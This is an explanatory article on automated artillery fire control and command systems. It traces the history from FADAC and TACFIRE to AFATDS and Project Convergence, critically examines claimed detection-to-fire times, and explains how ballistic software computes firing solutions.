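# Automated Fire Control and Command Systems for Artillery: Faster Targeting, Human Oversight and Reliability

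## How an artillery fire mission works and how computers entered it

Automated fire control and command systems for artillery are the computers, software and data links that an army uses to turn a report of a target into a shell or rocket landing on it. Some calculate how a crew must point its gun. Others match targets to guns, check a planned shot against the positions of friendly troops and aircraft, or carry messages between the people who must agree before anyone fires. Armies have used computers for parts of this work since the 1960s. In the 2020s they have also connected these computers to drones, radars and satellites, with the aim of firing within minutes, and sometimes seconds, of detecting a target.

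Nearly all of this concerns indirect fire, which is fire at a target the gun crew cannot see, aimed by calculation from coordinates. A tank gunner sees his target through a sight, but a howitzer crew many kilometres behind the front sees only its own field or tree line. Indirect fire became the US Army's main form of offensive artillery fire during the First World War, as Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). Since then, someone other than the crew has had to find the target, and someone has had to calculate how to aim the gun.

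### One mission, from observer to gun

A fire mission is one complete task of engaging a target, from the request to the report of results. It starts with an observer, traditionally a soldier with a map and a radio, but today often a drone operator watching a video feed. Radars can do the same job. The observer sends a location and a description of the target and asks for fire. The accuracy of the location depends on the method used to find it, and later calculations cannot remove an error in it. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery*, which the Army also uses, gives these planning figures for the error: zero metres for an observer with a laser, 75 for a radar that tracks shells, 150 for sound ranging (locating guns by their noise) and 250 for an observer without a laser. The figures date from 1999, and the zero is clearly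 a convention.

The request then goes to a fires cell, the headquarters staff section that handles artillery and other fire support. Its members validate the target, which under the U.S. Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60* (2023), means making sure that it meets the commander's criteria and that striking it complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They also carry out clearance of fires, which means checking that the mission endangers no friendly troops, aircraft or protected sites, and approving it. Shells fired at distant targets pass through airspace used by helicopters, jets and drones. The fires cell does not control that airspace alone, so it has to consult those who do and may have to delay or change the mission. Ezekannagha, writing for the Lieber Institute, identifies validation and resolving these conflicts as the main limits on how fast U.S. artillery can answer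 enemy guns.

The request for fire then goes to the fire direction centre, a team that uses software to turn it into orders for the guns. Its work has two parts, which computers took over at different times. Tactical fire direction is deciding whether to engage a target and, if so, with which unit, which ammunition and how many rounds. Technical fire direction is calculating the gun settings that will land a shell on given coordinates.

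*Delivery of Fires*, an older US Army manual chapter, describes the tactical half in detail. The fire direction officer can attack at once, wait until a current mission ends, pass the target to another centre or cancel. The decision depends on range, ammunition on hand and the distance to friendly troops; closer than 600 metres, some weapons may be ruled out. The officer also chooses an effect. Suppression hampers the enemy for about as long as the shelling lasts. Neutralisation puts a unit out of action temporarily and takes casualties of 10 per cent or more. Destruction takes around 30 per cent, which normally finishes the unit as a fighting force, and usually uses a great deal of ammunition. A target's importance also depends on the level at which the officer works. An automatic weapon that looks trivial from a battalion's fire direction centre may be critical to the battery supporting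 the company in contact with it.

Technical fire direction is closer to pure arithmetic. Printed firing tables relate range to barrel elevation, but only under standard conditions: air at 59 degrees Fahrenheit, no wind, propellant at 70 degrees, gun and target at the same altitude, and a non-rotating earth. The team corrects for every departure from these conditions, using a weather report, the gun's muzzle velocity, the propellant temperature and the shell weight. The corrections can be large. In one worked example in the U.S. Marine Corps manual, for a 155 mm shell that bursts high above the ground and releases anti-tank submunitions, a 19-knot wind moves the aiming point by 190 metres. The result is a direction, a barrel elevation and, where the shell needs one, a fuze setting.

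The crew lays the gun (sets it to those values), loads and fires. The observer watches where the round lands and sends back a correction, the centre recalculates, and they repeat this until the rounds fall close enough for the whole unit to fire for effect. Each correction reduces surprise. For planning purposes, *Delivery of Fires* assumes that half of the attacking infantry are standing and half are prone when the first volley arrives, and that all are prone for later volleys, which makes later shells considerably less effective. Artillery crews therefore want to hit the target with the first volley, without adjustment, which requires accurate coordinates and calculations.

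### Counterfire, and why guns move

Firing reveals a gun's position, because a shell follows a predictable path and a radar that tracks part of that path can calculate where it began. Counterfire is fire aimed at enemy artillery, mortars or rocket launchers. The US Army used to call it counterbattery fire. *Modernizing the King of Battle*, by the Army historian Dastrup (2003), traces the new name to 1976, when the Army gave the task to divisions instead of the larger corps and widened it to all of the enemy's indirect-fire weapons. The Army made the change because it expected to fight badly outnumbered in Europe, where one commander close to the battle would have to choose, hour by hour, between hitting enemy guns and supporting his own infantry.

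Proactive counterfire means finding and striking enemy guns before they fire, while reactive counterfire answers guns that have just fired. In *Counterfire at the Corps and Division*, Major Abner Gonzalez (2024) calls reactive counterfire "a math problem" that compares the time needed to acquire the target and deliver fire with the time the enemy needs to displace. If acquiring the target and delivering fire take longer, the shells land on empty ground. The Q-53, the radar that US counterfire mostly relies on, locates the point a weapon fired from at one moment. As the Lieber Institute article stresses, it does not show what surrounds that point or whether the weapon is still there.

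Ezekannagha describes a rocket launcher engaging a target 50 kilometres away. The rocket flies for roughly a minute. Checking the detection and the airspace, getting approval and sending the order take another one to two minutes, so the whole process takes two to three minutes at best. In *The Future of Cannon Artillery*, Colonel Tomlin, the assistant commandant of the US Army Field Artillery School, estimates that American howitzer crews have three to five minutes to get away before an enemy fires back. Both figures are planning estimates, but they are roughly consistent.

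Tomlin compares that window with an average from the National Training Center, the Army's desert exercise ground, where crews of the M777, a towed 155 mm howitzer, need more than 25 minutes to set up, complete a mission and move a safe distance. The comparison somewhat overstates the danger, because the enemy's response time is counted from the first shot and some of the 25 minutes comes before it. Even so, a towed gun that stays to finish a mission of any length will probably still be there when the enemy returns fire, and Tomlin concludes that US towed artillery "is no longer survivable on the battlefield".

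### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The time a staff has for its checks depends on the kind of targeting. The US Army describes targeting as a cycle of four steps: decide, detect, deliver and assess. The commander and staff first decide which targets matter and what they want done to them. The next steps are to find those targets, strike them, and determine what the strike achieved.

Deliberate targeting applies the cycle to planned targets, which the U.S. Army manual defines as targets known to exist in the area, with actions scheduled against them either at a set time or on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that the staff identified too late or did not select in time for the plan. Some are known targets that the staff had not planned to engage, and others are unexpected. Preparing a target may take weeks to months at a joint headquarters and minutes to hours at a tactical one.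 Reactive counterfire is at the fast end of that range because a battery that has just fired may move within minutes, and every step must be completed before it does.

There is time for all the steps only if people make some of the decisions beforehand. The commander has final approval over targeting but can delegate it, and can decide in advance which kinds of target to attack, in what order and by what means. For reactive counterfire, Gonzalez wants one headquarters to receive every radar detection and have full authority to decide whether to fire, with a particular unit standing by to do so.

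In practice, deliberate and dynamic targeting are hard to separate. *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* draws on Mark Odom's work as a senior mentor for US command-post exercises. Odom, a retired brigadier general, reports that divisions "uniformly cast aside their deliberate targeting plan on the day of execution" and strike whatever they find. He also asks whether a strike is still deliberate if a planned target turns up in another place and is hit by a weapon nobody had assigned to it. Doctrine has no clear answer. Even the U.S. Army manual says that the two categories, which it took from joint doctrine, do not map directly onto tactical operations.

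Odom sees drawbacks in both approaches. A deliberate plan can handle more targets and give each the best weapon, but it copes badly when the enemy moves. Dynamic targeting works from the enemy's current position, but it takes so much coordination on the spot that target information goes out of date, the weapon is often second best, and the intelligence officer who passes targets to the guns can process only a limited number an hour. Odom gives no counts, and exercises differ from war, but the bottleneck he describes is believable, and software might speed up this kind of work. He expects artificial intelligence to make dynamic targeting much easier, but he also expects scarce munitions and long target lists in a war with Russia or China to push divisions back towards deliberate planning.

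### FADAC, TACFIRE and AFATDS

In a manual fire direction centre, the "computer" was a soldier. One soldier plotted the target on the firing chart, a scale drawing of the ground showing the guns and observers, and read off the range and direction. Another worked out the allowance for the difference in height. The computer then looked up the firing tables, applied the corrections and announced the commands. Electronic computers were first used far behind the front. According to a US Army briefing to NDIA (2012), a defence industry association, two of the earliest, ENIAC and EDVAC, generated firing tables in the era of the Second World War.

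FADAC, the Field Artillery Digital Automatic Computer, brought digital computing to the gun position when the US Army introduced it in the 1960s. BRL's *FADAC* (1961), an entry in a survey of computers by the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, describes a rugged, portable machine for solving the gunnery problems of cannon, rockets and missiles. It still weighed over 200 pounds and needed a table and a generator. The operator entered the positions of the gun and target, and FADAC returned the settings. It took over the arithmetic of technical fire direction, while people still chose the targets, entered the data and decided whether to fire.

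Veterans' accounts of FADAC are mostly critical. Lieutenant Dennis Dauphin, a former fire direction officer in Vietnam, recalls in *FADAC* that the machine was painfully slow with the data for the first round and very fast with corrections. Infantry under attack needed the reverse, because they wanted to hear shells going out at once. His battalion went back to manual tools, mainly because the generator was so loud that it gave away their position. In *From Vietnam to the future*, Rogers (2025) cites another veteran, Paige Lanier, as saying that two soldiers could out-calculate the machine. A former FADAC repairman wrote for HistoryNet in 2023 that he had found filters clogged with dirt and had heard of crews using the computer as a coffee table. He had also heard that crews of the big 8-inch guns did use it for their calculations, since accuracy mattered more to them than a quick first shot.

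These recollections date from half a century after the events, and other evidence suggests that FADAC was more useful than they imply. From December 1970 to April 1971, the Army measured how an artillery unit performed using manual methods and FADAC together, to get a baseline for judging the next system. The U.S. Marine Corps later required a replacement by 1986.

That next system, TACFIRE (Tactical Fire Direction System), extended automation to the tactical half of the work. Captain William Beverley (1971) described the intended sequence in *TACFIRE*, an article in the Army's artillery journal. The observer keys the request into a small device, which sends it as a coded digital message. The battalion's computer works out which units should fire and with what data. The fire direction officer reviews the commands on a console, an operator presses a switch, and a printer at the battery types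 them out. Beverley predicted that the commands would be printed less than ten seconds after the call for fire, and that the system could plan for 30 firing units to attack 150 targets in fifteen minutes, where manual methods took several hours. He made these predictions before the main service test. The ten-second figure either left out the officer's review or allowed only a few seconds for it.

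Beverley expected TACFIRE in units by the mid-1970s, but development took more than ten years and ended only in January 1978. The GAO, Congress's audit office, advised the Pentagon to delay full production. Its *Review of Army's Efforts To Develop TACFIRE* (1978) lists unsolved problems with communications, maintenance and software, including at least 27 defects in the compiler, which translates programmers' code into machine instructions. The Army still approved the system that October. The last unit received it in 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

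TACFIRE changed what the fire direction officer spent time on. Before an operation, the staff entered what the manual *Delivery of Fires* calls commander's criteria: the effect the commander wanted on each type of target, the ammunition to hold back and the units to support first. The computer applied these criteria to every request, chose shells and firing units, and moved priority requests to the front of the queue for the officer to review. The officer could override the computer, but much of the judgement was now made in advance, in settings that someone had to keep up to date. The manual warns that guidance from earlier in a battle can become "dangerously wrong", and that a staff working by hand is much less likely to overlook the need to revise it. Falling back on manual methods was also difficult, because the battalion's TACFIRE shelter had no room for a manual team and the battalion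 lacked the people and equipment to keep a full one in reserve.

TACFIRE also removed a step between radar and gun, because new radars of the late 1970s sent it the positions of enemy weapons automatically. Dastrup writes that with one of these radars, the Q-36, gun crews could shell a mortar battery before its first rounds had landed. It is hard to believe that this happened routinely, because a mortar bomb is in the air for about a minute at most and the replying shell also needs time to reach its target.

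The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) began in the mid-1980s as the successor to TACFIRE. *RTX Raytheon to update AFATDS fire-support command and control* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) describes it as originally a rule-based expert system, a program that applies if-then rules to stored knowledge. Engineers at the time considered such programs artificial intelligence. Its designers wanted it to handle up to 120 requests for fire an hour at brigade level. The article dates its first operational use to 1996, with the 1st Cavalry Division, while Army writers usually date the software to 1995.

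TACFIRE chose among artillery units, while AFATDS matches each target to the most effective weapon among mortars, cannon, missiles, attack helicopters, aircraft and naval guns, according to FAS's *Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*. TACFIRE already sorted requests by priorities the staff entered. According to the manufacturer's account in Military & Aerospace Electronics, AFATDS uses sensor data to rank targets by importance and combines the commander's guidance with data on the situation to work out how to attack them. Commanders still had to supply that guidance, and officers had to judge the options the system produced. The US Army used AFATDS for three decades before it began replacing it in 2025 with a new program, the Artillery Execution Suite.

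## The time from detection to fire, and how much of it can be cut

Seven intervals separate the moment a target exposes itself from the moment a shell lands on it:

- Detection: until a sensor has picked up the target and produced its coordinates.
- Validation: until the staff has accepted the target.
- Clearance: until everyone who must approve the mission has done so.
- Computation: until software or a soldier has worked out the gun settings.
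- Transmission: all the time that messages spend travelling, or waiting unread, between the other steps.
- Laying: until the crew has loaded the gun and set it to the ordered direction and elevation.
- Time of flight: from firing to impact.

Gonzalez's "math problem" for counterfire applies to any target that may move. These intervals must add up to less than the time the target stays in place, counted from the same moment. Published figures rarely cover all of them. Sensor-to-shooter time ends when a usable fire order reaches the weapon, so it excludes laying and flight. Detection-to-fire time ends when the first round leaves the weapon, so it excludes flight. Both start when a sensor finds the target, so neither includes the search.

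In Ezekannagha's 50-kilometre rocket example for the Lieber Institute, about one of the two to three minutes is flight. The enemy crew decides how long it stays in place, and physics largely fixes the flight time, although a closer launcher can shorten it. An army can realistically cut only the minute or two of checking, approving and sending. Ezekannagha points out that every handover adds delay and a chance of error, and that a poor network or several layers of approval can quickly lengthen the process.

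In a US division, a target passes through several teams before a howitzer fires. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A strike cell vets the target, mostly by hand. The Joint Air-Ground Integration Cell, which manages the division's airspace, then chooses the kind of weapon. If it chooses artillery, a fire control element picks the unit, and a fire direction cell passes the mission to the howitzer. The process can take many minutes even if every team works quickly, because a message can wait at each step.

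A hypothetical example shows why it matters which interval an army shortens. Suppose an enemy howitzer stays in place for 180 seconds after a radar detects it. Validation takes 60 seconds, clearance 60, computation 10, laying 30 and flight 60, and messages arrive instantly. The total is 220 seconds, so the shell lands 40 seconds after the howitzer has left. Instant computation would reduce the total only to 210 seconds. Cutting clearance to 15 seconds instead would reduce it to 175, and the shell would land five seconds before the howitzer leaves.

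Doing steps at the same time also shortens the total. If the original 60 seconds of clearance overlap with computation and laying, the total falls to 180 seconds, which is a tie. If clearance is also shortened, the total falls to 160 seconds.

In this model, saving time helps only if it brings the total below the time the target stays in place. Real crews do not all leave after the same interval, so a saving of 45 seconds catches some of them and misses others. *A Change in the Way Artillery is Used* (Markov, 2025), which draws on military writing about the war in Ukraine, gives two to three minutes for a gun's fire mission and up to 20 seconds for a rocket launcher's volley, after which the crew leaves. Ezekannagha's best case of two to three minutes is barely fast enough to catch such a gun, and the rocket launcher will usually be gone.

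### The Ukrainian figures

Yaroslav Sherstyuk, a Ukrainian artillery officer, wrote a phone app for crews of the D-30, a Soviet-designed 122 mm towed howitzer. *Danger Close* (2016), a report by the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike on malware hidden in copies of the app, credits the app with cutting the processing of target data "from minutes to under 15 seconds". Elsewhere on the same page, the report cites Sherstyuk's press interviews and describes the saving as a reduction in the time to fire the gun. The NZ Herald, in its retelling, gave 15 seconds as the time needed to position the howitzer.

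Only the first version is plausible, since an app can do the arithmetic but cannot load the gun or turn its handwheels. The figure therefore covers only computation, and the only person CrowdStrike cites on the app's speed is the app's author. Crews that had calculated by hand would still have saved several minutes per target. The app would save nothing in the invented example, where computation already takes 10 seconds.

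Sherstyuk's later program, GIS Arta, assigns targets to guns within range. New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) puts the time from target acquisition to fire mission at "as little as 30 to 45 seconds". The US political blog Daily Kos says the time "from call to trigger pull" fell from around 20 minutes to around 30 seconds, and an anonymous website, Artificial Weapons, says the time for the fire mission fell from 20 minutes to under one minute. None of these sources names anyone who measured the times or explains what kind of mission used to take 20 minutes. An order could well reach a waiting gun in 45 seconds if one person approves the target and no aircraft are in the way, but that is a best case, as New America's phrase "as little as" indicates.

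Artificial Weapons also claims that the shorter cycle lets Ukrainian guns move before Russia can return radar-directed fire. This confuses the time before a gun fires with the time after it. Radar can locate the gun only after it fires, and most of the time GIS Arta saves comes before that. A faster order protects a crew that would otherwise have waited in the open for its mission, but it doesn't help the crew pack up and drive away faster.

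### Project Convergence

Project Convergence is a series of US Army trials that began in 2020 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. In one run, satellites photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state, where a program called Prometheus picked out targets. A second program, FIRESTORM, recommended a weapon based on the terrain, distances and available weapons. Operators approved the choice, and a long-range howitzer fired at a target 40 kilometres away. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that Army officials claimed to have cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

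Before 20 seconds was reported as a result, the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* had set it as the mark of success for the entire demonstration, which was to end with a howitzer firing. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, used a similar end point before the main trial, reporting "some success" in getting from satellite to shots fired in under 20 seconds (Breaking Defense, *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*). C4ISRNET later measured the 20 seconds from the collection of sensor data to the order to engage, which excludes laying and firing the gun.

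The 20-minute baseline is no more reliable. Fox News, citing senior developers, gave "as much as 20 minutes" for the old process and "as little as 20-seconds in some cases" for the new one. These figures compare the slowest old time with the fastest new one. Officials also told C4ISRNET that the result depended on network quality and the number of relays.

The proportional gain is smaller when flight time is included. In the 40-kilometre shot, identifying the target and sending the order took less time than the shell's flight. A 155 mm shell takes 75 seconds to fly 25 kilometres, according to *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, Sam Cranny-Evans's analysis for the British defence think tank RUSI. Adding 75 seconds to both the old and new times reduces a sixtyfold improvement to roughly thirteenfold (1,275 seconds against 95). Neither total includes the time to lay the gun.

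Outside observers were cautious. Roque, who watched the demonstration for the defence publisher Janes, wrote in *Lessons learned* that the Army had "seemingly achieved" its 20-second decision cycle, but also reported multiple misfires and doubts about the network. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the sequence was "supposedly accomplished" in that time. C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* reports that on the final day a glide munition missed after a drone lost its network connection, and a howitzer shell failed to explode.

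Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who commanded the exercise, answered that the Army had come to speed up the passage of information from sensor to weapon, not to practise precision fire. That is a fair defence, but it means the 20 seconds measured how fast a message could travel in a trial where programmers were rewriting the software every night. The following year, Murray gave less precise figures in Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*, comparing "tens of seconds" with the "tens of minutes" of a traditional call for fire, with a person approving each order.

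In 2021 the trial grew from about 30 technologies to more than 110 and brought in the other US services. Lieutenant General James Richardson presented its results in February 2022 at CSIS, a Washington think tank. The transcript, *Project Convergence*, quotes him as saying that soldiers at the National Training Center take 14 minutes on average from seeing a target to putting rounds on it, and that the trial "got that down to seconds".

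The 14-minute figure is a better baseline than the earlier 20 minutes because it is an average with a clear start and end. The "seconds" figure is much vaguer. If it also includes the time to impact, flight time alone would take a minute or more for a distant target. More than 300 analysts and data collectors worked on the trial, so the Army presumably has proper measurements, but Richardson gave neither an average nor the number of missions.

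Gary Lambert, who led the analysis, said at the same event that the team had concentrated on the path from the satellite down to the weapon. He said it had rather neglected how hard it is to get a satellite into position or wait for its next pass. A sensor-to-shooter time excludes that wait, during which the target may move.

In 2022 the trial ran into problems with airspace clearance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Convergence* (2022) questions the value of finding and engaging targets faster if clearing the skies then takes hours. Air Force computers sent requests for fire directly to other computers, but the senders received no confirmation that a request had arrived and could not tell when anyone would act on it, so they did not know whether the airspace would be clear. Staff fell back on secure chat. As in the invented example, a faster computer did not help while people were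 still waiting for clearance.

By 2024 the Army was reporting that data reached weapon crews "two orders of magnitude" faster than in the first trial. In Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024), Alex Miller, a science adviser to the Army's chief of staff, attributed this partly to changes in how staff handled information. They had stopped over-classifying it, a change that requires no new software, so they could send it to allies and other services without a person having to route it. They had also replaced slides and dashboards with a shared board of tasks.

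### Recent exercises and combat

Later exercises have produced few usable times, even though the Army's vice chief of staff described the July 2026 Project Convergence exercise as a test of "decision speed" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*). Many recent claims come from units trying out Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army's programme for one shared data network across a formation.

In September 2025 the 4th Infantry Division struck one target using the old AFATDS software and another using its successor, the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS). Breaking Defense compared the systems' set-up times but did not report a detection-to-fire time for either. During dry runs, soldiers spent more than two hours troubleshooting AFATDS because of a problem with how it counts days, while AXS was ready before the crew had dug in the howitzer. Because of that fault, the comparison does not show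 how long a mission takes when AFATDS is working properly.

In February 2026 the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii sent a mission digitally from an observer to a howitzer, without anyone retyping the data. *In the Pacific, 25th ID Soldiers lead Army's push* (Estrada, 2026) reports that this greatly reduced the time but gives no number. *LM Team's NGC2 Prototype Enables Live Fires Execution* (ASDNews, 2026), a Lockheed Martin release about its prototype for the same division, also reports less time between spotting a target and clearing the airspace.

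The most useful recent claim is about clearance, the checks on airspace, friendly troops and weapon readiness. These checks could previously take as long as 20 minutes. In December 2025 Major Walt Ange, who runs the 4th Infantry Division's air-ground integration cell, told The Washington Times (2025), "We've gone from minutes to, right now, seconds." If that holds in airspace crowded with drones and helicopters, it will matter more than any faster ballistic calculation. But the 20 minutes is again a worst case, and Ange's division was helping to develop the system he was praising. In the same tests AXS could not calculate some of the missions, and faster clearance does not help if the gun receives no settings.

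Outside the trials, delays of minutes still seem normal. Simon Evans of BAE Systems UK told Janes in June 2026 that data takes minutes to travel from the sensor through the command post to the gun. His company wants to cut that to seconds.

Combat figures come from interviews and reporting rather than timed measurements. Cranny-Evans, writing for RUSI, puts Russian targeting cycles at three minutes when the system works and 30 minutes in other cases. He calls three minutes essentially the physical limit. Subtracting 75 seconds of flight leaves 105 seconds for everything else, which fits Ezekannagha's one to two minutes. Defense One also reports three minutes for some Russian crews, even without advanced networks. Breaking Defense reports that forces in Ukraine must move within seven to eight minutes or come under fire. That rule would make little sense if most return fire arrived within three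 minutes, so the fastest Russian times are probably exceptional.

| Reported time | Starts | Ends | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-30 app: minutes to under 15 seconds | Crew has target data | Probably when gun settings are ready | CrowdStrike, citing the developer's interviews on the app's speed |
| GIS Arta: 30 to 45 seconds at best | Target acquired | Fire mission | New America, no measurer named |
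| Project Convergence 2020: 20 minutes to 20 seconds | Sensor data collected | Order to engage | Army officials, in C4ISRNET |
| Project Convergence 2021: 14 minutes to "seconds" | Soldier sees target | Rounds on target, at least for the 14 minutes | Richardson, at CSIS |
| NGC2, 2025: up to 20 minutes to "seconds" | Not stated | Airspace, troops and weapon checked | Ange, in The Washington Times |
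| Russian artillery: 3 minutes at best, otherwise 30 | Not stated | Probably impact | Cranny-Evans, for RUSI |

### How much speed matters

Speed matters most when the target moves. If a howitzer fires and leaves, a shell that arrives late is wasted, however accurate it is. *Fighting the Enemy's Artillery in the War in Ukraine*, a Polish study of the years 2014 to 2024, concludes that success against enemy guns now depends on extensive reconnaissance-fire systems that can detect a target and respond in real time. Colonel Vitalii Serdiuk, artillery chief of a Ukrainian airborne corps, says in the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *"Prometheus" brings firepower* (2026) that artillery today is also "the speed of information transfer and analysis".

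Speed can also protect a force's own crews. Markov estimates that moving into a firing position before receiving a mission adds at least a minute to the gun's exposure, so crews should stay hidden until their settings arrive. Fast digital orders make this practical. They may also compensate for a shortage of guns. New America reports that Russian artillery outnumbered Ukrainian artillery by 20 to one on parts of the front in 2023, and argues that GIS Arta let each Ukrainian unit take on more targets. This argument holds until the guns run short of shells or have to move.

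However, many artillery targets do not move. A trench or a bridge will still be there in an hour, so shells can reach it in time with or without a fast network. Markov notes that Russian crews sometimes even leave their guns in place and shelter nearby. Against such targets, the number of shells that arrive, their accuracy and their effect matter more than speed.

Soviet firing tables cited by RUSI prescribe 600 rounds from twelve 122 mm howitzers, or 50 per gun, within 15 minutes against infantry spread over 33 hectares. Two guns firing at the same rate would need an hour and a half, and hot barrels would slow them further. The infantry will generally have taken cover within the first 45 to 60 seconds. Adding ten guns would therefore change the result far more than taking a minute off the fire order, which would hardly affect it.

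Ammunition also limits a fast force, because an army that finds and clears targets faster will use up its shells faster. Carlucci (2026), in *The Urgent Need for Accelerating Cannon Artillery Development*, argues that recent wars have shown the importance of volume of fire and the stocks behind it. He writes that an ordinary 155 mm shell costs $820, a guided Excalibur shell $68,000 and a guided rocket $170,000, so one Excalibur costs about as much as 83 ordinary shells. Carlucci works at the US Army's armaments centre and is making a case for cannon research, but his argument about stocks is hard to dispute.

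Markov, by contrast, thinks that accuracy can replace mass and that one or two guns now do what whole batteries used to. He may be right when the target is a single vehicle or gun and the shells are guided or a drone corrects the fire. RUSI considers a battery with unguided shells unlikely to hit one howitzer in a tree line unless it fires a great many. However, a Ukrainian officer told RBC-Ukraine that Russian countermeasures had made the guided Excalibur shell harder to use.

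Better data can save more time than a faster link. Markov estimates that adjusting fire onto a target keeps a gun in position for more than seven to ten extra minutes. A crew whose data are good enough to skip the adjustment gains far more than the 45 seconds that saved the mission in the invented example.

In 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wanted newer 155 mm ammunition because older shells lack the range for guns to fire from outside the zones that enemy drones patrol (Petrov, *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls*). Fedorov also announced a new munition designed to wreck gun barrels and said it had destroyed 250 Russian artillery systems in two nights. The number is a wartime minister's claim, but the reason for the munition is credible. Ordinary hits often damage a gun without permanently disabling it, and the Russians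 repair it and return it to the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine found Russian artillery's weak spot and destroyed 250 systems* (2026).

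## What fire-direction software computes

A gun crew can skip the minutes of adjustment that Markov describes only if its first settings are very nearly right. For technical fire direction, modern software simulates the shell's flight in the day's conditions and changes the barrel's elevation until the simulated shell lands on the target. It no longer corrects values from printed tables.

### The firing solution

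The simulation needs the following inputs:

- Gun and target: the position and altitude of both. A shell comes down at a slant, so it lands short if the ground is higher than the software's figure.
- Muzzle velocity: the speed at which the shell leaves this particular barrel, which falls as the barrel wears.
- Propellant: the size of the charge and its temperature, since warm propellant burns faster.
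- Shell and fuze: the type, the weight and how strongly the air slows the shell.
- Weather: wind, temperature and air density at several heights, because a shell may climb through many layers of air.
- Latitude and direction of fire: needed to allow for the rotation of the earth.

The U.S. Army's *Operation of Gun Direction Computer M18* (1964), the manual for FADAC, explains the calculation more clearly than most later documents. The computer worked out the range and direction from the positions of the gun and target, then chose a charge and a trial elevation. It simulated the shell's flight in steps of a fraction of a second. At each step, it calculated the shell's acceleration from gravity, drag and weather, then updated the velocity and position. When the simulated shell dropped below the target's altitude, the computer stopped and measured the miss. It corrected the elevation and repeated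 the simulation until the miss was less than ten metres, then made a last small correction to the range. Finally, it adjusted the direction for crosswind, the earth's rotation and the sideways drift caused by the shell's spin.

The manual probably also explains why Lieutenant Dauphin remembered FADAC as slow with the first round and fast with corrections. If the target shifted by no more than 400 metres, the operator could press a button that adjusted the previous answer by trigonometry, which was faster but less accurate than simulating a new flight.

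Current software still works by repeated trial. Khalil, Rui and Hendy (2015), in *A Rapid Gun Firing Correction Algorithm Using Discrete Time Transfer Matrix Method*, use a standard rule for choosing the next elevation:

new elevation = old elevation − (distance by which the shell lands too far ÷ change in range per degree)

In one simulation, a 155 mm shell aimed at a target about 19 kilometres away lands 1,000 metres beyond it and 100 metres to one side. The rule then lowers the barrel too much, because each degree changes the range more at lower elevations. The next attempts quickly get closer to the target.

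| Simulated shot | Elevation | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30.00° | 1,005 m |
| Second | 25.31° | 326 m |
| Third | 26.33° | 18 m |
| Fourth, with direction also corrected | 26.34° | 2 m |

The method has trouble near maximum range, where raising the barrel adds little distance. In another case, the first shot misses by 709 metres, and the program stops at its 45-degree limit with the shell still 473 metres from the target. Khalil and colleagues count this as convergence. A real crew would need a stronger charge or a gun closer to the target.

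The two-metre miss in the table measures only how well the simulated shell matches the coordinates. Real shells miss by more, since no two leave the barrel at exactly the same speed and no weather report is exact. According to Vaisala's *Impact of weather on artillery accuracy* (2025), an uncorrected crosswind of about 20 metres per second causes a miss of roughly 500 metres, and a headwind of the same speed causes a miss of roughly 700. Vaisala sells weather instruments, but its figures are plausible at long range. In the Marine Corps manual's worked example, a wind half as fast moved the aiming point by 190 metres.

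Muzzle velocity is harder to determine than the wind. The U.S. Army's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (1996) singles it out among the causes of variation from round to round. Crews can measure it directly with a chronograph. They can also infer it from where earlier shells landed, but the FADAC manual warns that the inferred figure includes the effects of any errors in the weather report and the survey of the gun's position. That figure may therefore work well the day it is calculated and badly a week later.

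American gunners learn five requirements for accurate fire: accurate information on the target, the firing unit's location, the weapon and ammunition, and the weather, plus accurate computation (Marine Corps Association, 2024). Software reliably supplies only the computation. Because many guided shells depend on satellite navigation, the article proposes a sixth requirement, up-to-date knowledge of interference with it.

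Fire-direction software may fill in missing data with default values. If a FADAC operator left out the weather or the propellant temperature, the computer used the standard value. If he named no shell or fuze, it defaulted to high explosive and a fuze that bursts on impact. Values he entered stayed in memory until someone changed them, even after he switched the machine off. Defaults save time, but they also produce a normal-looking result from wrong inputs, as happened with a target's altitude in the fatal accident at Fort Drum, New York, in 2002.

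### One calculation for many armies

Most NATO gunners now rely on the same core program, the NATO Armaments Ballistic Kernel (NABK). The U.S. Army's *Armaments Center focuses on creating ballistic kernels for small arms armored vehicles* describes a ballistic kernel as a software library inside a fire control computer that calculates trajectories and firing solutions. Data on weapons and ammunition sit in a separate database, so engineers can add a new shell without rewriting the program.

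Fonnor (2018), in *Development of firing tables for accuracy stretches back more than 100 years*, credits the idea for the NATO Armaments Ballistic Kernel to Robert Lieske, who headed the US Army's firing tables branch in the early 1990s. Norway first used the kernel in 1998, in its ODIN fire support system. By 2018, it was in the fire control systems of at least 20 nations and in every cannon artillery system that the US Army and Marine Corps operated. With a shared program, each country does not have to write its own. Sharing also makes it easier for allies to fire one another's ammunition, which Sowa (2002), in *The NATO Armaments Ballistic Kernel*, gives as a reason for developing the kernel.

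The simplest flight models treat the shell as a point with mass and drag. The most detailed follow every movement and rotation of its body, which takes much more computing. The NABK kernel falls between the two (Corriveau, 2017). It follows the shell's path and spin and estimates the slight tilt that spin causes, which is enough to predict drift.

Sowa's diagram of the software also shows inputs including the positions of nearby and distant hill crests and of controlled airspace. Crests matter because a ridge can block a trajectory that would otherwise reach the target.

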